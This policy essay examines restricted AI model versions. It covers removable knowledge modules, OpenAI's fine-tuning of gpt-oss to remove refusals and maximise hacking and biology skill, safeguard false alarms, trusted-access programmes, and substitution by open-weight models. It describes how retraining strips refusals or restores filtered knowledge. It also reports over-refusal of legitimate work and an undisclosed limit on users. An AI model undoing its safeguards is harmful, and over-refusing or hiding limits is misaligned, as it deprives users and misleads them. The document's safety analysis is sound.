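An AI developer who filters training data has to train two models to get a full version and a reduced one, whereas IBM could get strong and weak encryption from one circuit. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to confine an ability to a removable part of a single model.

Shilov and colleagues reserved a small part of each layer for biology. When the model trained on an article labelled as biology, only the reserved part changed. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off so that the rest of the model learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. The model then needed 92 million tokens of retraining to recover its knowledge of biology, as many as a model trained on strictly filtered data. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6 per cent.

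This approach also handles labelling mistakes better than filtering does. According to Shilov and colleagues, the *Deep Ignorance* filter could catch 98 per cent of the hazardous documents only by flagging more harmless documents than hazardous ones. Flagging fewer documents would let more hazardous text through. With this approach, once the reserved part of the model has begun to specialize, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes that part too.

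Shilov and colleagues measured this effect by removing Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. Afterward, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million tokens of it.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its models had a shared core and four small modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Virology text always changed the virology module, but changed the core only about half the time. A developer can switch each module on or off after training, which gives 16 possible combinations. Training separate filtered models for five of these combinations would take five times as much computing.

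To measure what a reduced model had lost, they compared it with a full model at earlier points in the full model's training:

compute ratio = t / T

T is the length of the full model's training, and t is the point at which the full model could predict text on the subject as well as the reduced model does. A ratio of 1 means that the reduced model has lost nothing. In a small experiment on children's stories, they removed certain topics and then briefly retrained the models on them:

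| Method | Ratio after removal | Ratio after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Removable modules | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The modules did as well as filtering, while a small amount of retraining almost completely reversed unlearning. Even filtering left a ratio of 0.78, probably because predicting a story about aliens mostly requires knowing ordinary English, which the model can learn from the other stories.

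When removable subjects were allowed to change the core more often, the model's general performance improved but the removal was less complete. So a developer who wants the reduced version to benefit from training on virology papers must accept that it will retain some knowledge of virology.

In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters trained on the four realistic subjects, the modules still closely matched filtering. But each retraining attack used only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to restore some of the ability even in filtered models. They measured how well the models predicted text, not how well the models performed tasks. The cybersecurity text came from academic papers on security, networks and operating systems, so the experiment doesn't show that removing the module would make a model worse at breaking into a computer.

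If the method works on much larger models, it would suit a company like Anthropic, whose researchers helped write both papers. If Fable ran without the relevant module, a jailbreak could reach much less than it can now, when Fable shares all its weights with Mythos. A developer releasing open weights could delete the module before publishing them.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to avoid retraining an existing model from scratch by moving hazardous knowledge into removable "experts", the specialized parts of a model that uses only some of its weights for each token. Removing the experts still left 30.5 to 36.6 points of the WMDP-Bio score in the rest of the model until a further cleanup. That cleanup edits a model that has already learned the material, so it may be as easy to reverse as other unlearning.

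*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies a related technique to models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. It targets unwanted behaviour learned during later training rather than dangerous knowledge.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could, using the company's best internal training methods. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

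They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while preserving its general ability. They then gave it a web browser and trained it to do as well as possible in biology, and separately trained it to do as well as possible in hacking. They compared the results with o3, a more capable OpenAI model with closed weights, and, in biology, with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

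In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and scored lower on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 overall and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. OpenAI concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological ability that anyone could download.

Training the model on 264 hacking contest problems achieved little. Its score on professional-level problems rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints.

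*Deep Ignorance* measured how much retraining a safeguard could withstand. The gpt-oss study measured how capable the model became after a strong attack and compared that with what was already available. The second measurement is more useful for deciding whether to release a model, because it directly estimates the risk that release would add. It also tests the model an attacker would end up with, whereas a test of refusals covers only the model as released.

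Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same harmful training as gpt-oss, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from those models. This probably made gpt-oss seem to add more risk than it did. But OpenAI may also have underestimated what an attacker could get from gpt-oss, because its training sets were small, its tools were simple, and it did not retrain the model on the documents its filter had removed, which is the most obvious way to undo a filter. OpenAI wanted to release the model and cited these results in its decision, although SecureBio's involvement provides some outside check on the biology.

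The study also compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, another OpenAI model of similar general ability. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several other biology datasets by about half. It had not made those cuts for o4-mini, yet o4-mini did no better on biology than gpt-oss after both had similar training to stop them refusing requests. Wallace and colleagues suggested that an attacker might gain little by quickly adding biology text back. One explanation is that a model can learn nearly as much from half of a large collection as from all of it. *Deep Ignorance* removed far more of its target material, so the two results don't conflict.

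The capability levels in the gpt-oss study are out of date. Mythos 5 has since completed entire attacks on a simulated company network, although in a different test from OpenAI's. A developer releasing open weights today could reuse the study's design but could not rely on its reassuring result.

### Why facts are easier to leave out than skills

Most of gpt-oss's failures at hacking happened because it managed its time badly, made mistakes with its tools or abandoned promising approaches too soon. Training on ordinary programming work can correct all of these general weaknesses, so a developer could make a model better at hacking without training it on any exploits.

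A specific fact, by contrast, may appear in only a few documents, and a model that wasn't trained on them can't state the fact unless it can infer it from other material. O'Brien and colleagues think this explains why filtering worked for biology, even though earlier studies found that filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models safer. Unlike being abusive, answering a question about a laboratory technique requires precise information.

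Hacking requires some specific knowledge, such as how a particular defence works, but also a lot of general skill. To turn a crash into an exploit, a model has to read unfamiliar code, follow data through it, run experiments and interpret the results. A programmer fixing the same crash does much the same work. Filtering out every example of this work would also remove most of what makes a model useful for programming. Roland and colleagues list such overlap as a limit on any method of removing capabilities, including their own.

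The protein experiments show how training on permitted material can improve a restricted skill. Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered model to predict the effects of mutations, using only non-viral proteins. Its predictions for viral proteins improved too, closing 63 per cent of the gap with the original unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead, so leaving out the sequences still had an effect.

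Facts in neighbouring subjects also overlap, but less. In the largest *DETER* model, filtering medicine out of the training data harmed performance on biology questions about a third as much as on medical questions, and barely affected other subjects. Suppression harmed performance on biology only about a seventh as much as on medicine.

Few published experiments test filtering cyber material, and the academic papers Roland and colleagues used are a poor substitute for hacking practice. Moonshot's comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro is more direct because it tested working exploits, and the cuts reduced that skill only slightly.

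### Kimi K3.1 Pro since its weights appeared

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were not trained on the removed documents at any stage. K3.1 Pro is not filtered in the same sense, because Moonshot AI built it on Kimi K3. An attacker who retrained K3.1 Pro would be adding to a skill it already has, which should be easier than teaching the skill from scratch.

It is unclear whether anyone has tested restoration on K3.1 Pro since the weights appeared on 4 November 2026. Moonshot's comparison and the press reports about it date from October, when nobody outside the company could check the figures, as Maier noted.

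Such a test would be expensive. K3.1 Pro has more than 400 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models, so the $50 estimate for retraining one of those is little help in estimating the price. Outsiders would also lack the unfiltered build, though they could use its published score as a target. On Moonshot's own test, matching that build would add only 9.5 points to the released model's score.

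## What does a reduced version cost legitimate users?

Most people who use a reduced model lose very little. The reductions mainly affect biologists and security specialists, whose honest work can look like an attack. Security teams outside the United States have had the most trouble getting the full version.

### Harmless requests that look dangerous

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it knew that the biology classifier would catch many innocent questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the same work often serves both medicine and weapons. Scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. A classifier can't determine what someone will do with an answer, and a skilled attacker will present a dangerous task as ordinary research.

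Attackers are also rare, so most of the people a cautious classifier stops are legitimate users. Suppose the safeguards trigger in 40 out of 1,000 sessions, in line with Anthropic's figure of less than 5 per cent, and one of the 1,000 is an attempt at misuse. Even if the classifiers catch that one, the other 39 flagged sessions belong to legitimate users.

Those users still get an answer, but from a weaker model. That is probably good enough for a question about symptoms, but researchers may lose much more. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to bind to 12 chosen targets, an early step in making many drugs. Nearly half the designs worked, compared with a usual rate of 10 to 15 per cent. A drug company with access only to Fable 5.1 could not use that ability, though it would lose less than these figures suggest because the weaker Claude models can design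 proteins too.

Stricter safeguards also affect some people who work in neither biology nor security. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests practical programming, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent with its safeguards on. Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9 per cent. The stricter safeguards therefore kept the model from completing about one in twelve of the tasks it otherwise could have, though some of those may have involved security work.

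A user who knows that a weaker model has answered can at least try another tool, but at launch Anthropic limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI without telling users. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic (Fortune, 2026). It later apologized and said it would make the limit visible.

### Have the limits become narrower?

Anthropic argues that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have been worse for nearly everyone, because it would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for programmers and lawyers as well as biologists. A false alarm gives someone a worse answer, whereas one successful biological attack could be catastrophic. The argument is reasonable for a launch, but it becomes weaker the longer the broad limits last.

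Anthropic has narrowed them since June, more for some users than for others:

| Request | Fable 5 at launch | Fable 5.1, from September |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a medical test result | Usually went to Opus 4.8 | Fable usually answers |
| Professional work in virology, toxicology or molecular design | Went to Opus 4.8 | Goes to Opus 5 |
| Finding flaws in a program's source code | Usually went to Opus 4.8 | Fable usually answers |
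| Finding flaws in a compiled program | Went to Opus 4.8 | Goes to Opus 4.8 |
| Testing defences by simulating an attack, or writing an exploit | Went to Opus 4.8 | Goes to Opus 4.8 |

Patients and students gained the most from the change in biology. Anthropic first said that August's 85 per cent cut applied to all biology-related handoffs, but in September it described the figure as a fall in false alarms on elementary biology and medical questions. If the September description is accurate, a working biologist may have noticed little improvement. Anthropic said in August that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

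Anthropic said that people using its programming tool, Claude Code, could expect about 60 per cent fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that reduction came from better recognition of harmless requests, and part came from allowing Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws, which Fable 5 had not been allowed to do. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card for version 5.1 that the model's classifiers were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

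Neither percentage gives the share of flagged requests that were harmless, before or after the change. Outsiders can tell that the safeguards interrupt people less often, but not how many of the remaining interruptions are mistakes.

### How many people have the full version?

Trusted access can restore the missing abilities to people who need them. Anthropic's program for security work, Project Glasswing, began in April with about 50 organizations. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced about 150 more on 2 June, but estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if the number is only 200,000, the program had reached about one in a thousand of them.

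In October Anthropic made it easier to apply to its Cyber Verification Program and created three tiers of access, each including Mythos 5.1 and later models (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). According to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean summary, individual researchers can apply for the lowest tier, which covers work such as responding to break-ins and analysing malware. The next tier is open only to organizations and covers penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. Each higher tier blocks less but requires stricter identity checks and security.

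Applicants also give up some privacy. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the arrangement as closer monitoring in return for fewer filters. A bank or hospital with confidential code may find the 30-day retention rule hard to accept. Anthropic is developing a system that would store the data on the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is ready, some customers who already had an exemption can keep it.

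Some security teams can benefit from Mythos without using it directly. Since 21 August, companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the customer receives a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't ask the model for an exploit. This is probably the better compromise for a company that only wants to repair its own software, but it doesn't help a penetration tester, who has to show that an attack would work.

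Biologists waited longer than security specialists. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it promised them a trusted access programme "in the coming weeks". By 1 September it had enrolled only the first participants, chosen with the US government. In November it was inviting life scientists to apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's announcements don't give the number of people admitted to either verification programme, so we can't tell whether most of those who need the restricted abilities have regained them.

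Being left out of the security programme may also matter less than these numbers suggest. 三村 (2026), in *Anthropic、Cyber Verification Programを拡張*, reports that Glasswing had found more than 129,000 verified flaws by early October. Many partners maintain software that other organizations use, so people without access to Mythos receive the repairs as well. But Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck had become checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them, so an organization with no one to repair its software would gain little from finding more. On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet "achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

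Shared repairs don't help with software that an organization wrote for itself. A foreign power company that wrote its own control programs has to check them itself and would want the best model available.

### Defenders outside the United States

The June expansion of Glasswing covered more than 15 countries. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the new members, so the known names come mostly from press reports. FT中文网's *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* lists Canada, Australia, New Zealand, India, Japan, South Korea and eight European countries. It names the South Korean companies Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom, and two firms central to international finance, Euroclear and Swift.

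NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access. ENISA was the first EU body to get it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Anthropic told the European Commission only at the end of May, nearly two months after the first partners had started work.

Then came the US export order:

| Date in 2026 | Access to Mythos |
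|---|---|
| Early April | About 50 organizations get the preview model |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 replaces the preview for existing partners who want it |
| 12 June | The order cuts off Mythos 5 for every customer |
| 26 June to 1 July | Mythos 5 returns for approved US organizations |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 launches for US organizations only |
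| 6 October | Security teams can apply for Mythos 5.1 |

The new foreign members had at most ten days between the announcement and the order. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, so some may never have used Mythos 5. The order did not name the older preview model, and it is unclear whether foreign partners could keep using it.

Two months after the government withdrew the order, Anthropic was still offering its newest Mythos model only to American organizations while it coordinated with officials on adding others. A foreign company that wanted Mythos therefore depended on informal agreement between Anthropic and the US government. Applications opened in October, but it is unclear how many foreign organizations have gained access since.

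There is little public evidence of what the excluded organizations did in the meantime. Axios wrote that the outage had "stunted" the cyber capabilities of allies around the world, but it named no ally and described no attack that Mythos would have prevented. The excluded organizations could still use Opus 4.8, which was outside the order, and from September anyone could use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code.

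### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Fable 5's customers also lost the public model. It had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it, and customers could go back to the model they had used the week before. The same interruption a year after launch would have done far more damage.

Anthropic had included Fable 5 in several subscription plans at no extra cost from 9 to 22 June, but the model was unavailable for the last ten of those 14 days, so some subscribers lost access they had been promised. Legion LegalTech, the company with Canadian employees, was unusual in suing the government. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the outage's total cost to customers.

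Uncertainty may be the lasting harm to foreign customers. Fable 5 was available worldwide again by the time HLTH (2026) reported the end of the restrictions, but the government had kept the option of bringing back the licence requirement. A French hospital deciding whether to build a service on Fable has to allow for that possibility.

### Moonshot's argument for open weights

No government can switch off a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro that a hospital has already downloaded. The hospital's code can also stay on its own computers. Semgrep's *Kimi K3's Code Security Results Look Competitive*, a test by a company that sells security tools, calls this control a significant advantage for a security team. It rates the older K3's precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, less favorably. False reports add work for an organization that already struggles to check the real ones.

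Moonshot argues that open weights help more organizations secure their software, AsiaOne reported, but the company's filtering makes that harder. A security team checking its own software does much the same work as the model did in Moonshot's test, so the filter makes the model less useful to that team as well as to an attacker. A filter that worked better against attackers would also have made the model less useful for securing software.

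In practice, Moonshot can hold both positions because the filter removed so little that defenders still gained a good deal over K3. But the filter may hurt defenders more than it hurts skilled attackers. An attacker with enough money can try to retrain the model, while a small hospital will probably use it as released. Moonshot could reduce this unfairness by hosting the unfiltered version for vetted security teams, as Anthropic does with Mythos.

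### Did foreign customers change supplier?

The best-known examples of companies using Chinese models don't show that American restrictions sent business to China, which several commentators predicted during the outage. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) names three such companies: Lindy, an AI start-up that moved all its traffic to DeepSeek, and Coinbase and Shopify, which adopted several open-weight models. All three wanted to cut costs. Lindy and Coinbase are American. Shopify is Canadian, but Kitson doesn't connect its choice with the export order.

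One analyst whom Kitson cites thought that GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, offered similar business benefits at a fraction of the cost. That price alone would attract customers, even if the United States had never restricted anything. The reason for choosing Brokat in the 1990s was much clearer, because it won German banks by selling them the strong encryption that exported American browsers lacked.

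The prediction may still be right. Large companies take months to change suppliers, and those most worried about another order may keep Fable while they arrange a substitute, so they would not yet count as lost customers. Anthropic could test the prediction better by using its own records to compare how many American and foreign customers returned. Both groups lost Fable 5 for the same 18 days, so if a smaller share of foreign customers returned, fear of another order would be a likelier explanation than annoyance at the outage. Anthropic has not published that comparison.

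## Does a reduced version lower misuse or move it to other models?

A reduced version probably lowers some misuse and moves some to other models. It can delay the most difficult attacks by a few months, but it does little to prevent ordinary ones, because free models already work well for those. Nobody has measured the effect on total misuse. Researchers know far more about what substitute models can do than about what attackers do when a model won't help them.

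### Four possible outcomes

If an AI model won't help someone attack a company, that person may give up, switch to another model, find a way past the limit, or wait for a better model to come out. Foreign banks switched in the 1990s, when they bought German encryption instead of relying on 40-bit American browsers.

Count all the misuse that the full version would have attracted as 1. After the reduction, the amount left is

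remaining misuse = s·e + b·r

Here s is the share of these people who switch to a substitute, and e is its effectiveness compared with the full version. The share who get past the limit is b, and r is how much of the full ability they keep. People who give up or wait add nothing for now.

All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Case | s | e | b | r | Remaining misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
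| Mediocre substitute | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 48% |
| Good substitute | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 66% |
| Good substitute, and some people stop waiting | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 75% |
| Good substitute, and nobody gets past the limit | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0 | – | 67% |

In the first case, 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 per cent of the original misuse continues through switching, and 0.2 × 0.9 = 18 per cent continues through getting past the limit. In the second, another company publishes a much better substitute, and misuse rises by over a third although the original developer has changed nothing. In the third, a third of the people who seemed to have given up were only waiting, and they now switch too.

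In the last case, the developer stops everyone from getting past the limit, but they all move to the substitute, which is slightly better than what they had before, so misuse goes up by a point. Once good substitutes exist, a stronger safeguard reduces misuse only if some of the people it stops give up altogether.

The formula assumes that harm rises in proportion to ability, which is often false. For example, a criminal who needs a complete exploit gains nothing from one that is mostly finished. The value of e therefore depends on the task, so anyone estimating it has to choose one.

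### Kimi K3 as a substitute

The best published evidence on e comes from tests of the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran the tests in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the model's weights. They compared K3 with leading US models running without their usual safeguards, which is the right comparison for estimating e.

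The figures below come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), except the average US score on ExploitBench, the test based on flaws in Chrome. That score comes from Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). The last column divides K3's result by the US result.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models | Implied e |
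|---|---|---|---|
| Overall ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% | 0.42 |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in a full exploit, out of 41 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 | 28.5 | 0.60 |
| Attempts that completed the network attack, out of 10 | 1 | 6 or 7 | about 0.15 |

K3 would have been useless to an attacker who needed to take control of a browser, but more than half as good as the best models available for getting partway into a badly protected network.

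The last row also understates what a patient attacker could do. If each independent attempt has a one in ten chance of success, ten attempts have a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A model that succeeds six times in ten is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten attempts, so e is about 0.65 for an attacker who can try ten times. This assumes that nobody notices the failures. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

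Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports similar results from testers who ran K3 themselves. K3 was the first open-weight model they had tested to solve any of their long attack scenarios. No publicly evaluated model could solve these at the end of 2025, and closed models first did so in early 2026. K3 had no confirmed success on the hardest tasks, which involved looking for flaws in real software.

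Irregular attributed the remaining gap more to unreliability on long tasks than to missing security knowledge. If that is right, filtering security material won't preserve the gap for long, because developers are trying to make their models more reliable for every kind of work, and that helps attackers as much as other users.

In July, K3 was not clearly better than what Anthropic offered the public. Opus 4.8, which handles the cybersecurity requests that Fable 5 can't, scored 40 per cent on ExploitBench in Anthropic's tests. The two sets of testers may have run the benchmark differently, so the eight-point difference from K3 means little. But Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, while K3's safeguards did not stop the government testers from trying to write exploits or attack the network.

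These estimates of e are already old. K3.1 Pro is much better at writing exploits than K3 was, and the closed models have improved too. On 1 December, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. The July figures therefore can't be used to judge how well K3.1 Pro substitutes for Mythos 5.2, which would require testing both on the same tasks.

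### The lag in months

Researchers also express the gap as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. The lag matters for the fourth outcome because it is roughly how long someone has to wait for a free substitute.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the hacking ability of two open models with that of earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from Zhipu (Z.AI), did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated company network, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a separate index kept by the research group Epoch AI and a newer model, GLM-5.3.

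Lags in general ability tend to be shorter. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the lag in the length of tasks that models can handle. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days between the release of an open model's weights and that of the first public closed model with the same overall score.

| Open models | Ability | Lag in months | Source |
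|---|---|---|---|
| Released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 | Barry |
| Leading open models, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 | Mozilla |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 2.1 | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, the leading US open model | General | 5.8 | Raschka |

AISI concluded that the hacking lag had narrowed since 2025, but Barry's later figure makes the trend less clear. The two used different tests, and the choice of test matters a great deal, as Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* They call it a mistake to judge all models by one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. Raschka used one index for models from 2024 to 2026, so the two-month lag for K3.1 Pro should be read with some caution.

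A lag in months also doesn't show how much models improved in that time. In April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared, AISI saw some of the largest jumps it had ever measured. An open model four months behind could be a good substitute before such a jump and a poor one just after it. AISI said its results were not a prediction of whether open models would repeat those jumps.

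Defenders with trusted access have a longer lead than the table shows. Raschka measures the lead from the day a closed model goes on public sale, but Glasswing's first partners had Mythos Preview in April, two months before Fable 5 went on sale.

### What attackers choose

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, an account of how attackers were using AI. It concerns hacking frameworks, software that lets an AI model plan and carry out an attack with little human help. Security teams originally built such tools to test their own defences. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to these frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models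 or illegal API resellers", which sell access to hosted models without permission.

Some of these attacks have been serious. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

This is good evidence that attackers use the kinds of substitute s is meant to capture, but it doesn't show that they switched. Only people who would otherwise have used the full version count towards s. Many attackers may have chosen an open model because it was cheap. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long run against its simulated network would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but someone trying thousands of targets might well prefer it even if Anthropic sold Mythos to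 everybody.

The timing is also inconclusive. Moonshot published K3's weights in late July, and the NCSC dates the rise from September. Fable 5.1, which lets anyone look for flaws in source code, also appeared in September, as did any improvements the framework makers had been working on.

The NCSC's account is more informative about e. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the frameworks gave them no ability that a typical attacker would lack without them. The frameworks mostly made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, and could find a forgotten password or an unprotected interface in minutes. For that kind of work, an open model is probably a near-perfect substitute, and withholding the best exploit-writing model prevents almost none of it.

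An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues more broadly that "the genie is out of the bottle". It cites an independent evaluation of Moonshot's earlier Kimi 2.5, which came out within about two months of the closed models it was compared with. Kimi was competitive on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic restricts those two skills most, so the evaluation supports the article's argument for routine hacking but weakens it for finding and exploiting flaws.

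Resold access belongs partly under b, since a reseller's customer can avoid an identity check or replace a banned account. But if the hosted model is Fable, Anthropic's classifiers still screen every request. To reach the full version through a reseller, the customer would need access that a vetted organization had leaked or sold.

Open-weight models resist misuse much less. AISI's testers met few refusals from them, and when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a request, they repeated it. Retraining can also remove refusals, usually with little loss of ability, so r is close to 1 for a model whose only restriction is that it was trained to refuse.

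By July 2026, researchers had recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which terrorists got operational help from AI, involving at least 11 different tools. That variety suggests that restricting a single product would not stop most of them. It doesn't show whether anyone switched tools after a refusal. Much of the help a terrorist might want, such as advice on avoiding detection, also doesn't require an advanced model.

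An AI company can see the requests it blocks but not what the person does next. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in its commentary *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that Anthropic's data cover only its own models. More skilled attackers may use open models or other providers to avoid being watched. A fall in misuse on Anthropic's servers would therefore look the same whether attackers had given up or gone elsewhere.

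### What Moonshot's limit can achieve

Moonshot aims not to extend the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability, which keeps the added risk of a release low because an attacker could already get something as good. For the same reason, reducing the model's capabilities can't prevent much misuse.

Moonshot's test gives a rough estimate of how much the reduced version lowers misuse. The released K3.1 Pro succeeds 90 per cent as often as the unfiltered build, and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash succeeds 95 per cent as often. If no attackers give up, the cuts reduce successful attacks by roughly 5 to 10 per cent, and by less if people retrain the model. Success on one company's test is a crude measure of misuse, but the calculation shows that the limit could have little effect once DeepSeek's model was free.

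The limit may matter more for future models. If every open-weight developer followed Moonshot's rule, none would set a new high in hacking ability, and open-weight models would improve at hacking only as fast as public closed models did.

When one developer releases a reduced version of a model, nothing obliges other developers to do the same. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no widely adopted standard for deciding when a model is safe to publish openly. One company can judge a model too dangerous to release, and another can publish something similar after hardly any testing. The capabilities available to everyone therefore depend on the most permissive developer able to build them.

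Moonshot's reference point, closed models that have been public for at least three months, also changes when other companies change their policies. In September, Anthropic loosened Fable's limits on finding flaws, which let the public do more with a closed model regardless of any improvement in the model itself. Under a rule like Moonshot's, that change would eventually justify a more capable open release, which nobody could withdraw if Anthropic later tightened Fable's limits again.

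### Distillation

A rival might also copy a restricted ability by distillation, which means training its own model on the original model's answers. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic disclosed nearly 200 million intercepted exchanges linked to suspected campaigns involving Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI.

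That is an allegation by a competitor. Even if Anthropic has correctly identified who was behind the exchanges, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved the other companies' models.

Some evidence suggests that the gain from distillation was substantial. The News International reports that DeepSeek researchers estimated internally in October that their lag behind the best US models could grow to nine months, from about three to six, if they lost access to distillation completely. It also reports that American measures against distillation had already delayed Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. The DeepSeek estimate is more credible because the researchers know their own methods and the result is unfavorable to the company. But it reached the public second-hand, and it is a forecast of general ability, not a measurement of hacking ability.

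Hacking ability may be harder to copy than other abilities. Anyone collecting answers from the public Fable would get few about exploits, because the classifiers send such requests to a weaker model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber exploits* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so badly on exploits. K3 wrote no full exploits, even though its general ability was only 95 days behind at release by Raschka's measure. That gap is consistent with distillation, but also with Moonshot having copied nothing and not yet trained K3 much on exploits.

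Moonshot traced K3.1 Pro's skill at exploits to the company's own training data and exercises, which makes the question less important. An American company can close the accounts of people who copy its model, but it can't stop a rival from giving its own model similar exercises and scoring the results. A rival's model can therefore gain a restricted ability without distillation.

### Chips cut down for China

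The closest modern counterpart to a 40-bit browser is probably the weakened AI chip. After the United States restricted exports of its best AI chips in October 2022, Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections to other chips than the full versions. A year later the government restricted those as well, and Nvidia designed the H20, which had far less computing power. The restrictions did not stop Chinese developers. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800s. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it found the model still behind the leading American ones but saw growing depth in China's AI sector. The weaker chips may well have slowed that progress, but by how much is unclear, because Chinese companies could also distil American models and rent full-strength chips abroad. According to The News International,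 Moonshot recently cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia. The deal suggests that Moonshot was not content with cut-down chips.

### The case for a real reduction

Supporters of reduced versions can argue that delay prevents harm even if substitutes eventually arrive. AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar without the safeguards. If defenders fix a flaw during that time, attackers who find it later can't use it.

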